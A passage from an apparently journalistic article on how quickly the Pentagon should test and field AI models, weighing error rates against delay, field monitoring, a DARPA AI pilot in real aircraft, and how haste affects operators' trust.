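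Delay also does harm when nothing becomes outdated. Suppose a staff relies on 1,000 outputs a day from a model that gets 10 per cent wrong, and a new model would get 5 per cent wrong. Each month of waiting means 1,500 extra errors. For some jobs, the harm from these errors easily outweighs the risk of fielding the new model sooner. Josh Wallin, who wrote a report on military AI testing for the think tank CNAS, worries that the Pentagon will slow itself down by treating all AI alike, when software for personnel paperwork needs much lighter tests than a weapon.

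New models are not always better at a given job. Suppose three in four cut the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, while the fourth raises it to 20. A force that installs every model immediately lowers its average error rate to 8.75 per cent. A force that tests first, and keeps the old model when the new one is worse, lowers it to 6.25 per cent once testing ends. If the tests always give the right answer, testing first produces fewer errors overall unless it takes up more than two-thirds of a model's useful life. For a model with a useful life of three months, a few weeks of testing would therefore reduce total errors.

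Field use can replace some of this testing. The strategy calls for operators to try AI in the field, report back within days and get updates faster than the enemy can adapt. A force that could spot a bad model in its first week and go back to the old one would lose little by skipping some of the tests. But this works only if somebody checks the outputs, and three of GAO's ten respondents didn't know whether anyone would be monitoring theirs. Shanahan suggests training people to test AI within combat units, so that updates don't always have to go back to a central facility during a war. These testers could supply the feedback the strategy depends on. Shanahan also thinks rushing AI into the field to beat China is risky, because forces will discover its faults in battle.

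### What haste does to trust

Kane and Chaudhry accept that the Pentagon should have removed many of the barriers long ago, but they argue that compressing evaluation into 30 days defeats its own purpose. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators will learn not to trust it and will work around it. The Pentagon made much the same argument in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, which said, according to GAO, that trust would overcome people's hesitancy and so speed up adoption.

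Wallin describes an AI pilot, developed by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that easily beat a human in simulated dogfights. When DARPA put it in a real aircraft, with an experienced test pilot aboard who could take over, the pilots kept switching it off, often because of the novel manoeuvres that had excited people in the simulator. The software had gone through plenty of testing, but without the people who would have to fly with it. Wallin therefore wants operators to take part from early in development.

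Hasty fielding could also lead to too much trust, which Kane and Chaudhry fear as well. How much operators trust a system probably depends on whether they can see its failures. If a planning tool repeatedly sends aircraft out without enough fuel to return, a staff will soon stop using it. But a trawler that an agent has inferred looks the same on the map as one that somebody has seen, so officers may keep relying on the agent while its errors accumulate. Since the word "tested" was enough to sway the West Point cadets, an official promise of rigorous testing may also win operators' trust before they have seen any results.
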